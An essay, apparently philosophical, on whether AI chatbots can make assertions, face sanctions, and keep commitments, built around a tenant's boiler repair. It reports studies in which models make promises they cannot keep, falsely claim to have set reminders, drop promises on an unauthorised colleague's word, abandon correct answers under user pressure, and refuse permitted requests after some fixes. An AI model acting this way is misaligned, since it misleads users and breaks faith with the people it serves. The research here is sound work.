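When the assistant tells the tenant that her repair is urgent after all, it doesn't obviously lose anything by correcting itself. A human clerk might be embarrassed to make the same correction, and if he misjudged enough repairs, his colleagues would stop taking his word. For Butlin and Viebahn, a difference like this determines whether something can make assertions at all, since they require an asserter to be open to sanction and to have outputs with a descriptive function.

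Google's dialogue model LaMDA is an early example of a system that may have gained that function through further training. Its developers let it consult a search system, a translator and a calculator, and *LaMDA* (2022) describes how they scored it for "groundedness", or whether its replies rest on known sources. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, from the same year, could also look things up, and its developers trained it on people's ratings of its replies. Butlin and Viebahn see sanction as the obstacle in both cases.

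The sanction requirement is meant to explain why a neighbour who says "It's raining" on a dry day breaks a rule of assertion, while a parrot that says the same words doesn't. Pagin, whom Williams and Bayne quote, compares assertion with chess, which nobody can play unless the rules of chess are in force. Something must put the rules of assertion in force for the neighbour but not for the parrot. Perhaps she understands them, or intends to commit herself to them. Butlin and Viebahn argue that the rules are in force for her because other people can sanction her when she breaks them.

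The rules philosophers have proposed for assertion don't settle whether a speaker must have something to lose. Cappelen and Dever list several in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), such as asserting only what is true or only what one knows, and none includes a penalty. They suggest asking whether a machine-learning system could follow each rule, and setting aside merely human features until some notion of assertion fits. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever neither work out such a theory nor show that it would improve on existing ones. That objection is fair, but the claim that assertion requires exposure to sanctions also needs a defence.

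### Credibility and the thermometer

The sanction that Butlin and Viebahn have in mind is a loss of credibility. As Williams and Bayne explain it, this has three parts:

- Hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker, because it goes against her interests.

People can keep track of how reliable and consistent a chatbot is. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots may also be sensitive to these assessments, because developers use human ratings to shape how a model replies. They don't think losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, and they explain why this matters with an imaginary thermometer. Users press a button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. They track its accuracy and it responds to their verdicts, but it seems implausible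 that they are sanctioning it.

LaMDA and Sparrow both fail because, although people's ratings could change their output, there was little reason to think that a low rating went against anything they cared about. Butlin and Viebahn don't define interests, but they suggest that to have them, a system would probably have to be conscious, or at least care about something in itself or its surroundings.

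The thermometer is weak support for this conclusion. Williams and Bayne point out that, unlike a speaker, it also can't defend a reading, switch from stating to warning, or understand what it displays. If it could do all of these things, we would feel less sure that it wasn't asserting anything, even if it still had no interests. Young children are also a problem for the requirement. When an adult tells a toddler that her "dinosaur" is a rhinoceros, she can learn from the correction, but losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that toddlers don't yet assert. Williams and Bayne prefer to say that toddlers and chatbots are both partly open to sanction.

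On balance, the assistants of 2026 have a better claim to sensitivity than LaMDA and Sparrow, though this depends on what sensitivity involves. Training on ratings leaves a model with habits that past raters liked, and it could have those habits without registering that anyone is judging it now. But if the tenant tells a current assistant that she no longer believes it about the weather, that can affect its next reply, and next week's too if its memory is on. LaMDA and Sparrow also worked from the conversation, so this is a difference of degree. Newer models are less sensitive in one respect, because developers now train them partly on automatic checks that don't depend on a hearer's opinion, such as whether a program runs. But engineers could make the thermometer more responsive in similar ways without giving it any interests.

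### Candidate sanctions

A correction from the user, a low rating, retraining, restriction and withdrawal might each count as sanctioning a model. They differ in who loses something and in whether they affect the running model that gave the tenant her reason.

A correction does affect the assistant, since its next reply depends partly on her message that the bedroom is at thirteen degrees. But she is the one who loses time, typing while the flat stays cold. The assistant may well apologise. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) note that people use apologies to express remorse, take responsibility and repair trust, whereas chatbots routinely produce something with the linguistic form of an apology. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, accepts that chatbots adapt to what users type but denies that they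 do so by reflecting on the norms behind their conduct.

A low rating usually doesn't affect the running model. A click on a thumbs-down button normally goes to the association or the developer and doesn't enter the conversation text, so it doesn't change the next reply. If the developer later trains on such ratings, they shape another version of the model. The loss falls on whichever company has to explain its poor satisfaction figures. Even the imaginary thermometer is a better candidate for a sanction, because the device that recalibrates is the one that gave the wrong reading.

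Retraining takes up the developer's staff time and computing time. It can start from the weights used in the tenant's conversation, so it may change something that helped produce her reason, but the conversation will be long over by then. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) argues that holding something responsible requires an action, such as a penalty, that aims to shape its future behaviour. Improving a model fits that description, but only trivially, in Dai's view. Improvement is also impossible when a model already works as well as it can and still causes harm.

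The association could restrict the assistant by cutting off its access to the booking system, or withdraw it from the website. Either way, the association would need more people on the phones, and other tenants might wait longer for an answer. Both measures would affect every later conversation, including those that would have gone well. The model's weights would stay the same, and the developer's other customers would continue to use them.

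If a clerk loses his bonus in January for misjudging a boiler in November, the person who made the mistake bears the loss. Correcting a model changes the system that gave the reason, but it isn't clear that the system loses anything. More expensive measures mainly burden companies and their customers. These measures may also do nothing for the tenant. Löhr argues that a speaker's obligations are to a particular hearer. If so, a better model next spring wouldn't meet the obligation to the tenant.

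### Whether being disbelieved could be bad for a model

Retraining or withdrawal would still be a penalty if it went against something the model cared about. One argument that a model could care, in a thin sense, uses List and Pettit's definition of an agent. They define an agent as something with states that represent its surroundings, other states that specify how it requires things to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. Dai accepts that a capable language model seems to meet this definition, with its prompt and fine-tuning supplying the motivation. The line about callouts would then give the assistant an aim, and the tenant would frustrate that aim if she stopped believing the assistant and rang the office for an emergency engineer. Losing credibility would therefore be bad for the assistant relative to that aim, whether or not it felt anything.

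Dai rejects this conclusion, drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who holds that agents are things to which something matters. Taylor gives the example of a computer calculating a payroll. If someone else runs exactly the same program tomorrow to calculate pi, then the machine is calculating pi. Its purpose comes from its users, whereas people and animals have purposes of their own. Dai adds that even a model trained to judge itself against written principles gets those principles from people.

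Children get many of their purposes from their parents, so where a purpose came from doesn't determine whose it is. Taylor's example is more convincing as an argument that the machine's purpose changes whenever its user's does. That applies well to the line about callouts, which the association could delete at any time, but less well to dispositions from training, which stay with a model from one customer to the next. Dai thinks no experiment can verify or rule out that a system acts from purposes of its own. If so, Butlin and Viebahn's requirement makes whether a model asserts depend on something nobody can check.

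### Penalties and lost entitlement

A sanction on a speaker can take effect even if she doesn't mind it, just as a disallowed goal doesn't count even if the striker doesn't care. On Brandom's account, a speaker who can't meet a challenge to a claim loses her entitlement to it, whether or not she suffers. This is compatible with Schlangen's (2025) view that breaking a commitment must be able to have consequences. The consequences he lists range from mild annoyance to losing status or freedom, and entitlement is itself a status.

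We can describe rules of assertion without mentioning penalties. Zheng and colleagues represent each candidate rule as a table of what their imaginary speaker, Robin, may say in each situation. One rule lets her assert only what her evidence justifies, and another only what she believes. Neither requirement applies when she is reading aloud or teasing. The tables don't include what other people will do to her if she breaks a rule.

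Those who think of sanctions as penalties can reply that hearers have good reason to want speakers to risk something. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that anyone who asserts something in public should stake some reputation on it, and that two identical texts can deserve different treatment if different thinking produced them. A speaker who will suffer for a mistake has a motive to check first, which matters because the hearer usually can't see whether she did. This is a sensible reason to want a penalty, but it applies to whoever can do the checking. If the association would be penalized for a bad answer about boilers, it has a motive to test the assistant before tenants use it, whether or not the assistant has anything at stake.

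Companies are a difficult case for the idea that sanctions must hurt. In 2023 the British data regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data, but a company has no mind to feel the loss. If a penalty must be felt, the fine penalised only people connected with TikTok. If a penalty need only frustrate the aims of whoever receives it, a company may be open to penalty, but then so might a language model. A defender of the requirement could say that a company's losses matter because they reach owners, managers and staff, who have interests, whereas a model has no such members. But this defence makes it odd to say that the company itself is being punished. If the housing association were fined, some of the money might come out of its repairs budget, and the tenant could end up bearing part of a fine meant to vindicate her.

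Loss of entitlement is easier to apply to companies. If an ombudsman rejects the claim that eight degrees is mild enough for a newborn, the association is no longer entitled to use it to turn down other families, and its feelings are irrelevant. This doesn't explain why the association would comply. Kun argues that a sanction can compel an actor to take part in the process and accept the judgement. So penalties may be necessary to make an organisation give up a claim, even if they aren't what makes the claim no longer acceptable.

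A person who doesn't care about her reputation is a test case for both accounts. Suppose a retired caretaker tells visitors that the lift is safe. She knows that nobody in the building believes her any more, and it doesn't bother her. She is still making a claim, and a visitor can still ask how she knows. The penalty account can explain this only if losing credibility can be bad for her even when she doesn't mind. It can, since she would want people to come if she shouted that there was a fire. Her interest in being believed depends on other things she cares about, such as staying alive. Butlin and Viebahn can therefore explain her case, but the same reply works for a model only if it cares about something too. The entitlement account is simpler, because if the lift has just failed its inspection, she has lost the right to say that it is safe, whether or not she cares.

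A broken thermometer poses a difficulty for the entitlement account, because people stop relying on it too, yet we don't normally say that it has lost an entitlement. The difference must lie partly in what a speaker can do about the loss. The caretaker can produce a later inspection report, admit that she was wrong, or stop sending people to the lift. The tenant's disbelief alone doesn't make a model open to this sort of sanction. The model would also have to give up the rejected claim and whatever depended on it. If it concedes that the cold is dangerous and then offers the same visit in six days, the tenant has withdrawn its entitlement without any effect on its conduct.

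A penalty also can't replace a reason. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes that a system should make a flat claim in high-stakes settings only with a certificate, which supplies grounds that others can contest. The paper separates these grounds from anyone's responsibility for the claim, and neither can substitute for the other. Compensating the tenant, for example, wouldn't show that her baby was safe. In *The Testimony Gap* (2025), by contrast, the philosophers Sparrow and Flenady hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

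### Kun's conditions in the boiler case

Kun, like Bovens, defines accountability as a forum's ability to request information from an agent, discuss it and impose a sanction. The tenant is in a different position with the model than with the association.

| Condition | The model | The housing association |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | She can ask and will get a reply, which may not show what produced the first one | She can ask staff, who can look up the assistant's instructions and her conversation |
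| Discuss it | She can, though a later conversation may contain no trace of it | She can, with someone who is able to change the decision |
| Sanction | She can correct it and reject its claim, but no penalty clearly affects it | She can complain to a body that may order redress, or go to court |

Kun holds that accountability requires a sanction strong enough to make an agent cooperate. By that standard the model isn't accountable to her. It could still be answerable in a limited way if it gave up claims that she had successfully challenged. Kun proposes that the forum question a responsible party, such as a developer or operator, and that changes to the AI should follow. The sanction needn't be severe. In an audit of the hiring-software company pymetrics, the only sanction was that the auditors would publish their findings, after giving the company 30 days to deal with any bad ones.

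Some writers would leave sanctions to customers, who can stop using a product that works badly. Kun compares this to a king of England who tells his barons to trust him, and to leave England if they think he plunders too much. Even if the tenant stops using the assistant, she can't easily leave the landlord that relies on it.

A forum also needs someone who can obtain the information. Kun describes how the school district in Houston used a company's secret algorithm to evaluate its teachers. The results helped decide who lost their jobs and who got a pay rise, yet neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software had produced those results. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm, and the district stopped using it. A fine would give the housing association a motive to find out why its assistant cited the weather, but, like the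 Houston district, the association might not be able to.

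## Whether a model has commitments that last

If the assistant withdraws a claim on Tuesday and makes it again on Wednesday, the tenant has gained very little. A withdrawal, or a promise to send an engineer, is useful to her only if something that took part in the exchange still exists afterwards and behaves differently because of it.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that a chat window may have several models, a set of retrieved notes and a good deal of other software behind it, even though its single name and single column of text make it seem obvious that only one thing is there to hold a commitment. So we need to ask which part, if any, could hold one overnight.

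### Five things that might hold it

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), asks which of these things a user is talking to. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he looks for a single system that really processes the user's messages, lasts through the conversation, and has reasonably coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it seems to have. He doesn't require the system to have a mind. A system has what he calls "quasi-beliefs" if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something with beliefs, and he accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them.

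The weights are the longest-lasting part of the model, but Chalmers rejects them as the holder of beliefs because a model in this sense is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different conditions to have one coherent set of beliefs. The lack of change matters most for commitments, because a promise to send the tenant an engineer tonight leaves no trace in the weights. Löhr's learning system would differ in this respect. The same weights may also have helped produce a message telling another tenant that nobody could come.

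A running copy of the model is a more natural candidate, but we can count copies by machine or by conversation. If a copy is a particular machine, it may not last until the tenant's second message, because large services can process one reply in New York and the next in Texas. One chip can also work on many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore considers what he calls a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the hardware.

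Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance by pointing to the internal results that the software stores for each token as a model reads a text, and uses in processing later tokens. By their count, a single prediction 101 tokens into a text uses 64,000 links to these stored results in Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models. Some of the stored results work rather like intentions. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", researchers found that an internal state representing "rabbit" was active before the line began and helped steer the words towards it. If the software switched to another model halfway through the line, the new model would receive only the words so far. It would have to compute its own internal states from them, and might end the line on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model probably brings a new mind into the conversation.

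Services sometimes switch models in mid-conversation, for instance to send a hard question to a slower model. Chalmers prefers to say that the same speaker continues after the switch. He identifies the speaker with a thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. Beckmann and Butlin may well have the better argument about minds, but Chalmers's view works better for commitments, because a change of model destroys a private plan but leaves the public words unchanged, and on Brandom's account the public words are what commit a speaker.

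The thread usually ends when the tenant closes the window. It continues if she reopens yesterday's chat, because the software passes on the whole history, but not if she starts a new chat. A promise to send an engineer should hardly depend on which button she presses. Switching on the assistant's memory doesn't clearly help, because the software then passes on some notes, whereas Chalmers's definition requires the conversational history. He could loosen the definition, but he would need to say how much of the past a note has to contain.

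Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that threads have even this much unity. Software could in principle alternate between two models at every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, each lasts about one token. On that view, nothing in the machinery lasts long enough to finish the sentence "I will send an engineer". People hold speakers to whole sentences, so if Congdon is right, whatever the sentence binds must lie outside the machinery that produces it.

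The fourth candidate is the character that the assistant presents, with its name and its patient manner. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that such characters plausibly exist and have beliefs and intentions, because nobody could predict the conversation efficiently without assuming that they do. They locate the character in the exchange between the user and the software, so it can survive a change of model, but they argue for its continuity only within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the bolder view that the same character is one mind wherever the model adopts it. The association's assistant would then be one speaker with commitments to hundreds of tenants, and in any one conversation it could access almost none of those commitments.

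Characters also depend on outside support. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) tested agents that run over many sessions and found that a persona did not last once the system prompt stopped stating it, even after 15 turns of conversation. The agents went back to describing themselves as Claude, an AI assistant. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin found that a conversation's past can matter a good deal. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine" and slightly altered the stored internal results for its earlier replies. The model then called itself a "language model" all ten times they asked. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but in both, the character lasted only while the software kept supplying what sustained it, which was the system prompt in the first and the stored results in the second.

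A more basic difficulty is that whether a commitment binds a person doesn't depend on their character. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod went through his brain. Beckmann and Butlin use his case to show that an individual can survive a drastic change of personality. If he had borrowed money from a workmate before the accident, he would still have owed it afterwards. Two people with the same character also don't owe each other's debts.

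That leaves the deployed service, which consists of the assistant, its prompt, its records and the organisation that runs it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out that the model in such a service handles each call independently, so a provider that wants a lasting history of advice must store it outside the model. Any serious account of responsibility must therefore include developers and operators. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns legal liability, similarly describes a "thin" AI identity, which connects an AI's actions to the people or organisations behind it.

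| Candidate | New conversation next day | Next day with memory on | After the developer replaces the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same numbers, with no trace of her exchange | Same numbers, which now receive a note as input | Different numbers |
| Running copy (virtual instance) | A new one | A new one that receives the note | A new one, of a different model |
| Conversation (thread) | A new thread, unless she reopens the old chat | A new thread that contains a note about the old one | On Chalmers's view, the old thread can continue if she reopens it |
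| Character | Same name and manner if the prompt is the same | The same, plus the note | Survives as far as the new model follows the prompt |
| Deployed service | Continues, perhaps with a log of the exchange | Continues, with the log and the note | Continues |

*The Artificial Self* argues that an AI's identity has several coherent boundaries, including the instance, the model and the persona. That may be right about minds, but it is a poor basis for promises, because anyone who could choose the boundary afterwards could assign the promise to someone else. A tenant who has been promised a visit needs to know who owes it to her before she decides whether to spend the night at her sister's.

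### A lasting record and a lasting bearer

A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, defends Chalmers by comparing the thread to an online shopping cart. Many machines around the world may store and update the cart, yet it is a real, persisting thing that customers can use. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that a thread can owe anything. The cart records what a customer wants to buy. If she pays and the goods don't arrive, she complains to the shop, because the shop owes her the goods.

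A lasting record of a commitment is therefore not necessarily the thing that has the commitment, and whatever has it can last without keeping a record. Suppose a self-employed plumber promises on Monday to mend a boiler on Friday, and on Wednesday a blow to the head wipes out his memory of the whole week. He has written nothing down, but the customer has his text message. If he misses the appointment, she shouldn't blame him. Once she shows him the message, though, he can hardly reply that somebody else made the promise. Her record is enough that he ought to mend the boiler, or at least explain why he can't.

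When a plumber has promised a customer something, her message about the promise is enough to hold him to it because he is still there. If she sends the message to another plumber by mistake, that plumber learns about the promise but owes her nothing. Other people can preserve a commitment by keeping a record of it, but whoever made the commitment must still be there to owe it.

Philosophers who explain personal identity through memory might say that the plumber has lost too little to count as a new person. On Derek Parfit's account, a person at one time is continuous with a person at another if overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and intentions connect them, and most of the plumber's chains are intact. But even if the accident had destroyed them all, his bank would still expect him to pay his mortgage, and most people would probably agree with the bank. So we seem to hold people to promises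 and debts on a cruder basis than psychological continuity. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that chatbots lack this continuity, because each step in a conversation is a separate event and only the transcript connects the steps. Even if he is right, something may still be bound by what the chatbot said.

The housing association doesn't even need a continuous memory for its commitments to last. Suppose it wrote to tenants in 2011 promising new windows within fifteen years, and everyone who worked there then has left. It lost its own copy of the letter in an office move. A tenant who kept hers can still demand the windows, and the present staff can't refuse on the ground that none of them signed it. The association still exists as an organisation with a budget and a board, and it can receive the letter, check it and order the windows.

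Suppose the tenant pastes yesterday's exchange into a new chat. The new running copy has the record, but it isn't clear whether it is more like the injured plumber or the stranger who received his message. Keeling and Street discuss a similar case from Birch, in which a doctor hands over to a successor with clinical notes. The notes don't make the two doctors psychologically continuous. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of the same model are functional duplicates, which two doctors never are.

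That reply may help with whether a mind continues, but not with promises, since a man doesn't inherit his identical twin's promises however alike they are. The doctors are a better comparison. If the first one promised the patient a scan, she can reasonably expect the second to arrange it, because the clinic took her on as a patient and both doctors work there. For the same reason, the tenant can expect the new copy of the assistant to honour yesterday's promise, even if the copies have nothing in common except that both work for her landlord.

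An assistant with its memory on may look more like the plumber, if he had kept a diary. It reads the note and acts on it, which might seem to be all that a commitment requires. Destroying the record tests this. The plumber still owes the visit if his diary burns. If the association wipes the memory store, the association still owes the visit too, but nothing in a new conversation connects the assistant with the promise any more closely than it connects a different landlord's assistant. Someone who insisted that the assistant still owes the visit without knowing it would have to say which of the candidates for "the assistant" she meant. The service has most clearly survived, and its obligations are the association's.

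### Promises that nothing can carry out

Even a speaker that lasts can make a promise it has no way to keep. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied how often language models do this. They write a commitment as

$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$$

Here $x$ owes $y$ the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds, within the period $\delta$, unless $\rho$ releases $x$. If a chatbot replies "I'll remind you tomorrow", then $x$ is the chatbot, $y$ is the user and $\alpha$ is the reminder. A commitment is empty if the action would come after the current turn and nothing in the system's tools or software could carry it out. A turn is everything the system does between receiving the user's message and handing control back to the user. Whether a commitment is empty depends only on how the system is set up, so the researchers could judge each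 one from a single reply without waiting to see what happened.

A promise can be empty because the system lacks the tool to keep it, as when it offers to email a summary but can't send email. It can also be empty because the system won't be running when it is supposed to act, or because the promise depends on someone the system can't instruct, as in "A colleague will call you back". The researchers also counted two related failures. The system may claim to have done something it hasn't, such as "Reminder set", or it may promise to set a reminder and not use the tool it has for doing so.

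The test used 293 requests: 93 for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each for monitoring something, arranging a callback, delivering something later, and remembering something for next time. The models answered them in five setups. One had no tools, and another had a few basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one thing to the basic tools: a scheduler, a memory that lasts between sessions, or a way to pass tickets to human staff. In half of the runs, the prompt included a short paragraph stating what the system could do after the conversation, and in the rest it left this out.

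Four open-weight models of between 8 and 14 billion parameters made empty promises or false claims to have acted in 45.9 per cent of their replies when they had no tools and the prompt stated nothing. Most of these failures were empty promises. The best of the four models failed about 35 per cent of the time and the worst about 60. Basic tools brought the overall rate down to 32.8 per cent, memory to 28.8 and a scheduler to 14.8. Memory helped less than the scheduler partly because the models often said they had saved something when they hadn't.

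Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent of its replies, mostly telling users that it couldn't do what they asked. It never falsely claimed, in any setup, to have acted. The 4.4 per cent figure needs some caution because GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled every reply, including its own. It also ran with some reasoning, which the researchers had switched off in the smaller models.

The figure of 45.9 per cent is probably too high as well. When people labelled a sample of the replies, they often disagreed with the automatic checker, reading a refusal or a question where it had recorded an empty promise. If all such disagreements count in the models' favour, the rate is still at least 31.5 per cent. The choice of requests affects the rate even more. After finding almost nothing suitable in public chat logs, the researchers wrote templates for about half of the requests. The models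 failed on 51.7 per cent of the requests made from templates, 26.2 per cent of those taken from commands to voice assistants, and 12 per cent of those from customer support. The study shows that small models readily make promises they can't keep when users invite them to, but it doesn't measure how often users do this.

The researchers tried three remedies. The simplest adds the paragraph of facts to the prompt, for example that the system runs only when the user writes. The second, a "capability card", goes further and tells the model to use the right tool immediately or admit that it can't help. In the third, the checker examines each finished reply and the model rewrites any that fail. A model that refused everything would never make an empty promise, so the researchers also measured how often each remedy made the models decline requests they could have met. The table shows the changes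 for the small models, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, models couldn't fulfill any of the requests, so no refusal was needless. When they had a scheduler, the facts alone made no difference, and the card led them to refuse reminders they could have set. Rewriting did best, although it added 5 points of needless refusals when models had memory instead of a scheduler. It also only makes the reply honest, so the user learns that nobody has set a reminder but still doesn't get one.

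The requests to remember something matter most for the tenant. With no tools and nothing stated, the small models failed on 82 per cent of them. She might easily tell an assistant about her newborn and read that it will remember this, when the information won't carry over to the next conversation. The association, not the model, decided this by leaving the memory off, and often nobody tells the tenant or the model.

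On the view that the company speaks through the model, some of these promises are less empty than the study's definition implies. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant that somebody will ring her tonight, but it has no way to contact the staff. Tang and colleagues would count the promise as empty, since an agent can't commit a third party it is unable to instruct. But if the assistant has authority to speak for the association, or appears to, then the association has made the promise, and its staff could easily keep it by phoning her. The association will probably break the promise, because nobody there knows about it.

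### Who may cancel an assistant's promise

Several of the same researchers studied what models do with promises that are possible to keep. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) put an assistant in a simulated workplace chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks it to book a meeting room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. After some unrelated messages, someone tells it not to bother. Then the agenda becomes final, and the assistant has to decide whether to book the room.

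Wei and colleagues hold that only the recipient of a promise, someone the recipient names, or someone the employer's policy authorises can cancel it. If an assistant has promised Alice that it will book a room, her colleague Bob can't cancel the promise on his own authority, and her manager can't cancel it just by outranking her. If Bob reports that Alice has changed her mind, the assistant should ask her. The assistant can therefore go wrong by dropping the promise on Bob's word, or by booking the room after Alice has cancelled. The researchers varied who spoke and how, what the policy was, how long the assistant had to wait and what it had promised, which gave 1,440 episodes. They report six models' results on the 1,080 episodes that they hadn't used for preparation.

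Without a stated policy, the small model Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promised action, such as booking a room, in 69 per cent of runs after the person it had made the promise to cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never acted after a direct cancellation, but it dropped the promise in 89 per cent of runs when a colleague told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent. When the person cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague at least two thirds of the time.

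A paragraph stating who may cancel a promise helped the larger models a good deal. GPT-6.1 Sol went from handling half of the episodes entirely correctly to 81 per cent, mostly because it began to ask the person owed. The small models also checked more. Without the paragraph, Gemma-4-12B asked the person owed after only 10 per cent of second-hand reports that she had cancelled, and with it, the model always asked. But the small models still often carried out promises that she really had cancelled, apparently because they lost track of what had happened. A record helped with that only if it was up to date. When the researchers supplied a note that listed each promise and whom it was owed to, but not whether she had cancelled, Gemma-4-12B carried out cancelled promises in 74 per cent of runs, up from 53.

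The researchers then let five of the models keep their own ledger of promises and changes. Gemma's rate fell to 4 per cent. But without the rule about who may cancel, the models also recorded cancellations from people who had no right to make them, in 42 to 85 per cent of the relevant runs, and then acted on them. With both the ledger and the rule, GPT-6 Luna handled 83 per cent of episodes correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the rule alone. A lasting record therefore isn't enough even for good behaviour, because a model can follow a record that is wrong.

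The study has important limits. The messages were scripted, everything happened in one channel, and most runs used a single sample with the models' reasoning switched off. Some models forgot promises that nobody had cancelled. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 64 per cent of runs, so a model that drops a promise after Bob's message isn't always obeying Bob. The researchers also wrote the assistant's original promise and inserted it into the conversation. This made the episodes comparable, but it meant that each model, like the second doctor, was carrying out a promise it hadn't produced.

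### From promises to reasons

Neither study tested reasons, which bind a speaker differently from promises. Someone who promises to visit has to visit later, while someone who says that a repair can wait because the weather is mild has to avoid contradicting that claim and defend it if anyone challenges it.

In one way, a language model can defend a reason more easily than it can keep a promise. A chatbot without a scheduler can't send a reminder at nine o'clock because it won't be running, but a challenge arrives as a message, which sets it running. Tang and colleagues treat promises that depend on the user's next message separately for this reason. The tenant can come back a week later, paste in the sentence about the forecast and ask for a defence, and she will get some reply. Her own record can be enough for that, as the customer's was with the injured plumber. However, a reply defending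 the sentence doesn't show that whatever produced the reply was ever bound by it.

Alice can release the assistant from its promise by cancelling the booking she asked for, but the assistant can't excuse itself. With a claim, the speaker can withdraw it whenever she likes, though she may have to deal with what people have done because of it. Her hearer can't make a bad claim acceptable by letting it go. If the tenant writes "never mind", the claim that a newborn can wait six days in the cold is no easier to defend to the next family. So the rule that fixed the larger models' mistakes doesn't carry over from promises to reasons. A ledger of promises needs a list of people who may change an entry, but no such list could provide what a ledger of reasons would need, which is a way to distinguish a successful challenge from mere insistence.

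The small models' habit of acknowledging a change and then acting as if it hadn't happened does carry over. An assistant that did this with reasons would concede that the mild forecast was irrelevant and then rely on it again. Across separate conversations, it could do this without being careless if it had no record of the concession.

The weights support consistent judgement better than they support promises. A reason applies to similar cases, so a speaker who thinks eight degrees is mild enough for one household should say the same of the next, or be able to explain the difference. Two conversations that run on the same weights with the same prompt will often produce the same judgement, even though no memory connects them. Nobody could keep a promise to a particular tenant that way. But if the tenant convinces the model that its judgement was wrong, the next conversation is likely to repeat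 that judgement, because the weights and the prompt have not changed.

If the association's repairs manager accepts the tenant's objection, they can add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to treat a flat with a newborn and no heating as urgent. Every later conversation then starts with the correction, including those with tenants who never complained. The line will still be there when the developer replaces the model, though the manager would be wise to check that the new model follows it.

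## Whether models stand by their reasons and revise them under challenge

The repairs manager should add that line only because the tenant's objection was good. If she had objected that six is her unlucky number, the manager would have had no reason to change the prompt, and the assistant would have been right to stick to its answer. A speaker behaves well under challenge if she defends her reason when the challenge is weak and withdraws it when the challenge is strong. She has to withdraw it openly, because other people may be relying on it. The strength of a challenge depends on the support the challenger offers at the time, not on whether the challenger turns out to be right. Credible evidence can point to the wrong answer, as Shapira, Cheng and Orgad note in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), and an unsupported claim can happen to be true.

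A speaker can fail by giving in to pressure. If the tenant only repeated that the assistant was wrong, and the assistant agreed, it would have dropped its reason without being given grounds to. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's excessive deference to what its user seems to believe. A speaker can also fail by qualifying a claim without conceding anything. The assistant would do this if it replied that eight degrees may be manageable for many households, depending on the circumstances, and left the visit as scheduled.

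### Yielding to insistence and updating on evidence

A model that changes its answer whenever anyone objects will correct its mistakes and abandon its correct answers at the same rate, so counting changes of mind isn't enough. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured good and bad changes separately. They first asked a model a question on its own. If it answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. If it answered wrongly, it received a note supporting the correct answer, such as the opening of an encyclopaedia article. In another version, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. The questions covered popular misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and arithmetic problems.

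| Model | Drops a correct answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a note | Corrects it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models changed their answers more readily when a user challenged them without offering any support than when a note gave them the answer. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because users challenged them on questions they had got right, while the notes were for questions they had got wrong, which were presumably harder. The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Gemma abandoned 96.4 per cent of its correct answers in fact-checking but only 20 per cent in arithmetic.

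Ma and colleagues then tried to train models not to give way under pressure. After training on examples of keeping a correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave way 32.9 percentage points less often on the fact-checking questions, but it also corrected itself 53.7 points less often when it received a note. The researchers then trained the models on examples of both keeping a correct answer and correcting a wrong one. Resistance to pressure and openness to evidence did not both improve in seven of the sixteen combinations of model and subject.

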